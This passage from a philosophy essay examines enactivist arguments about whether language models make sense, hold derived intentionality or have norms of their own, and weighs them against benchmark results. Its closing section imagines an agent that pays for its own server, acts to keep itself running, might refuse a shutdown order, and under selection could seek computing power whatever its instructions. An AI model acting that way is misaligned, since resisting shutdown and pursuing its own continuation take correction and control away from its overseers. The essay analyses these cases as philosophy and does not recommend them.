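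Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same idea in terms of levels of derived intentionality. Human writing has derived intentionality, a model trained on it is a second-order derived system, and the text the model generates is a third-order product. Earlier signs and tools also had derived intentionality, but they did not generate new things that had it. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, count slightly differently and place the models themselves at the third order. The more important claim is that every such chain starts with people.

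The levels are harder to apply when an AI agent writes itself a note that no person ever reads. The words still get their meaning from English speakers, as Searle's French sentence gets its meaning from French speakers. But the note also guides what the agent does next. *AI Wellbeing* holds that such agents satisfy the hypothesis that thinking operates on sentence-like representations, and remarks that "their language of thought is English!" The origin of the words does not settle whether an agent that uses them this way has a belief.

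Drawing on Millikan's theory, the philosopher Grindrod argues that a language model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if he is right, this does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, and so does not justify attributing mental properties to it.

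### Bodies, partners and something to lose

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann reached a similar conclusion in 2024, starting from language instead of agency. They criticize the assumptions that a language is a complete thing that can be modeled and that data can capture all of it. For enactivists, language is something people do. It involves bodies, participation in exchanges that no single speaker controls, and precariousness, because a speaker can lose something if an exchange goes badly.

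One of their examples is "algospeak", the substitute words people invent to get past moderation software, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invent these words because they care whether their posts stay up. A language model can learn these words from the posts without ever having had a post of its own to keep up.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks their article is "really wrong" and says he knows of nobody who believes that language models are complete in either way. His objection seems fair. No human speaker has mastered the whole of English either, so incompleteness can't distinguish people from models. But it doesn't address the point about having something to lose.

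In Cuffari and colleagues' account of participation, two people who talk each bring their own norms, and the conversation can take both in directions neither planned. A chatbot has no norms of its own, so only the user takes up the meaning and carries it forward. Cuffari and colleagues call this "susceptive sense-making".

Part of Cuffari and colleagues' evidence comes from a 2026 study by Rasenberg, Fischer and Dingemanse of chat logs from early ChatGPT users. When users said they were about to supply some files, for example, the model often gave a long and useless answer before receiving them. The logs support the claim that users do extra work much better than the claim about autonomy. Engineers could train a model to wait for the files, and Cuffari and colleagues would still say that it had no stake in the conversation.

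### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, who formulated the two principles for enactive machines with Ziemke, thinks enactivists have not faced up to how well language models write. The dilemma he describes in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* comes from four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Using language competently requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a living body.
3. Language models do not have living bodies.
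4. Language models use language competently.

Many embodied and enactive theorists accepted the first two claims and expected the fourth to stay false. Froese thinks the fourth is now true, so one of the first two must be given up. He criticizes Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintained in 2024 that no AI system comes close to recognizing what is relevant. He thinks much of the support for their position comes from failures that AI has since overcome. He also warns them against giving up the first claim, because they believe that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience, and competence without sense-making would make it harder to say what experience contributes.

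Froese gives up the second claim instead. He proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with technological embodiment. Enactivists would then have to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

This is a large change from Froese's work with Ziemke, which made a self-generated identity necessary for sense-making. If sense-making means evaluating interactions as good or bad for one's own continuation, fluent writing is not evidence of it, because a model's continuation does not depend on what it writes. Froese could use the term more broadly, for any reliable grasp of what is relevant. Language models would then qualify more easily, but sense-making would no longer imply that anything matters to them.

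Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, makes a smaller revision. He calls language models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making through dialogue instead of a body. He treats them as part of extended human agency, so they do not need purposes of their own.

Froese had earlier helped to defend the opposite solution. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus, much as a real participant might have done. They explain how the model could give this answer without having any experience. People's experiences shape how they use words, which leaves patterns in written text. A model learns and recombines these patterns, and readers fill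 in the missing context. Competent output thus depends on sense-making by the people who wrote the texts and the people who read the output, not by the model.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt later put this in terms of "co-text", the surrounding words, and context, the situation in which people use them. A model has only co-text. Co-text can make up for missing context to some degree, and Durt thinks it can do so remarkably well.

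This answers Froese's warning better than he allows. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, but birds still need their wings to fly. Likewise, a machine might reach by statistics what people reach through experience. Enactivists can no longer argue, though, that only sense-making could produce competent language. The explanation from patterns also needs extending, because Durt and colleagues devised it for models that had learned mainly from human text. Engineers now also train models by rewarding successful results, including in mathematics and programming, and a model may find solutions unlike anything people have written. But a model can learn from rewards, as it can from text, without having a life to protect.

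Functionalists would reject the terms of the dilemma. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world's causal structure that maps onto human concepts, then whatever has that internal model understands those concepts. On this view, differences between silicon and neurons cannot settle whether it thinks. Probing experiments support the argument's condition more clearly for models trained on Othello moves than for models trained on ordinary text. The argument is also limited to understanding, and *Against Coercion* treats aims and desires as a more complex issue. *AI Wellbeing* argues that many theories allow language agents to have desires, but it adds that functionalism gives no answer until someone specifies which functional role a desire has to play.

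*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. It identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite structure that generates correct outputs across a domain, and holds that current language models have such a structure. A pocket calculator would seem to meet this definition too, at least for sums. The definition also requires a standard of correctness, which enactivists say a machine gets from people.

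### Performance and organization

Enactivists make claims about both the performance and the organization of language models, often in the same paragraph. Performance is what a model can do, and organization is what produces and sustains it, regardless of what it can do.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models only react to prompts | Performance, though it depends on what counts as the system | A system that carries on and changes course without new instructions |
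| Models have no memory | Performance, with the same qualification | A system that uses what it stored earlier |
| Models do poorly as agents | Performance | Success at long tasks without help |
| Models do not maintain themselves | Organization | A model whose activity keeps its parts in existence |
| Models have no norms of their own | Organization, together with the premise that norms come from self-maintenance | A self-maintaining model, or a good argument against the premise |

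Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model "has no internal state" and that using one leaves no trace in it except the text it has produced. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Their description is accurate for a network whose connections no longer change, but not for an AI agent that keeps notes, if those notes count as part of the agent. Enactivists have little reason to exclude the notes merely because they lie outside the network, since enactivists count a diving insect's air bubble among the conditions by which the insect sustains itself.

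The claim about reacting changes in the same way, because an agent that searches for information, reads the result and revises its plan is responding to changes it brought about itself. Someone had to start the agent, but the first prompt no longer determines each later step. Cuffari and colleagues already describe models that take notes, search the web and manage calendars, and still call them non-autonomous, so their verdict evidently does not depend on models being passive or forgetful.

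Barandiaran and Almendros reported that models scored far behind people on tests of acting independently, and suggested that errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. If each step of a task succeeds 98% of the time and a single error makes the task fail, the chance of completing n steps is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at 35 steps. To complete long tasks, an agent must therefore make far fewer errors or recover from those it makes.

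Agents now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR (January 2026), in "Time Horizon 1.1", gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

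The second figure is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results" (METR, March 2026) also described a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about running a household. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that agents cannot make much progress without someone to correct them.

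Barandiaran and Almendros also cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, as easy for people and hard for models. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every puzzle, while the best frontier model scored below 1%. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A large part of its success thus depended on something like the notes in *Memento*, which is another reason to judge the whole system and not only the network.

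### Whether the claims about organization are testable

These results are not evidence for or against the claims about organization. A model would not repair its processors by solving a 16-hour problem, or even a 16-week one, and it would lose nothing it needs to try again if it failed.

Claims about organization can be tested against evidence, although *Enactivism: Progressive, Pluralist—or Just Halfway Empiricism?* (2026) remarks that enactivism "sits uneasily with Popperian falsifiability", the requirement that a scientific theory rule out something we could observe. For example, if a model wore out whenever it stopped producing output, it would be wrong to say that it is not precarious. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that repair, goals and the interpretation of symbols mostly come from outside in present machines, and they call this a claim about engineering, not about what is possible.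 An engineer could refute it by building a machine that did these things itself.

Building such a machine could not test the premise that only self-maintenance gives a system purposes. Functionalists have a similar problem, because a high score doesn't prove that understanding is a matter of causal role. Both premises have to be judged by argument and by how well they explain clear cases.

Enactivists have nevertheless lost some of their evidence. Hubert Dreyfus and others argued that computers would lack common sense because they had no bodies or situations of their own, and the failures of AI seemed to confirm this. Durt and colleagues accept that practical advances have made at least some of these arguments obsolete. Enactivists can still claim that bodies explain human common sense, but they can no longer cite AI's failures as evidence for it.

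### An agent that pays for its own computer

Software could come closer to the three conditions if its continued running depended on its work. Suppose an agent built on a language model rents a server for c a day and earns e a day by doing jobs online. Its balance m changes as

dm/dt = e − c,

and the hosting company shuts it down if m reaches zero. The equation has the same form as the one for Luisi's oleate vesicles. But the vesicles could not respond to a shortage, whereas the agent can look for more work or a cheaper server when m/c, the number of days it can still pay for, gets low. That is at least close to adaptivity.

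*OpenLife* (2026), which explores artificial life with language-model agents, treats lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. The renting agent fits this description. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, but a system can have these skills without depending on them.

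The renting agent is precarious in its activities but not in its files. Its working, earning and paying sustain one another, and all of them stop if one does. Its files do not decay, so if the company keeps them, someone can restart the agent later, like the vacuum cleaner with a flat battery. If the company deletes the only copy, the loss is permanent, but it is caused by the company's policy, not by the agent's processes failing to maintain the files. The agent therefore comes closer to meeting Barandiaran's earlier definition, which does not require chemistry, than to meeting Jonas's standard of metabolism.

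Being told by people to stay in business does not by itself rule out the agent's having goals of its own, just as having designers does not rule them out for the bacterium with 473 genes. But a new instruction could make the agent give away all its money and shut down, whereas no instruction could make a bacterium thrive without food. What the agent pursues may therefore be unrelated to what it needs. The two would be more closely connected if many slightly different agents had to earn enough to keep running and those that failed disappeared. The survivors would tend to seek computing power whatever their instructions, much as bacteria swim towards what fed their ancestors.

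Barandiaran and Almendros remark that a system able to create its own norms could accept people's commands but could also revolt. Refusing an order to shut down would not be enough to identify such a system, because an agent instructed to keep earning money might also refuse, since it could not earn after a shutdown.

The agent's individuality remains the weakest part of the case. Its income keeps a server running, but other people make the chips, generate the electricity and repair the building. An individual can depend on others, as many plants depend on bees and reward them with nectar. But a plant builds its own leaves and roots from what it takes in. The agent is more like a virus, which relies on a cell's machinery to make its parts. If the agent also paid to replace worn-out chips, its activity would help maintain its hardware, though people would still make the chips. Such an agent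 could count as an individual if individuality requires only that a system's activity sustain the processes it depends on, but not if the system must produce its own components.
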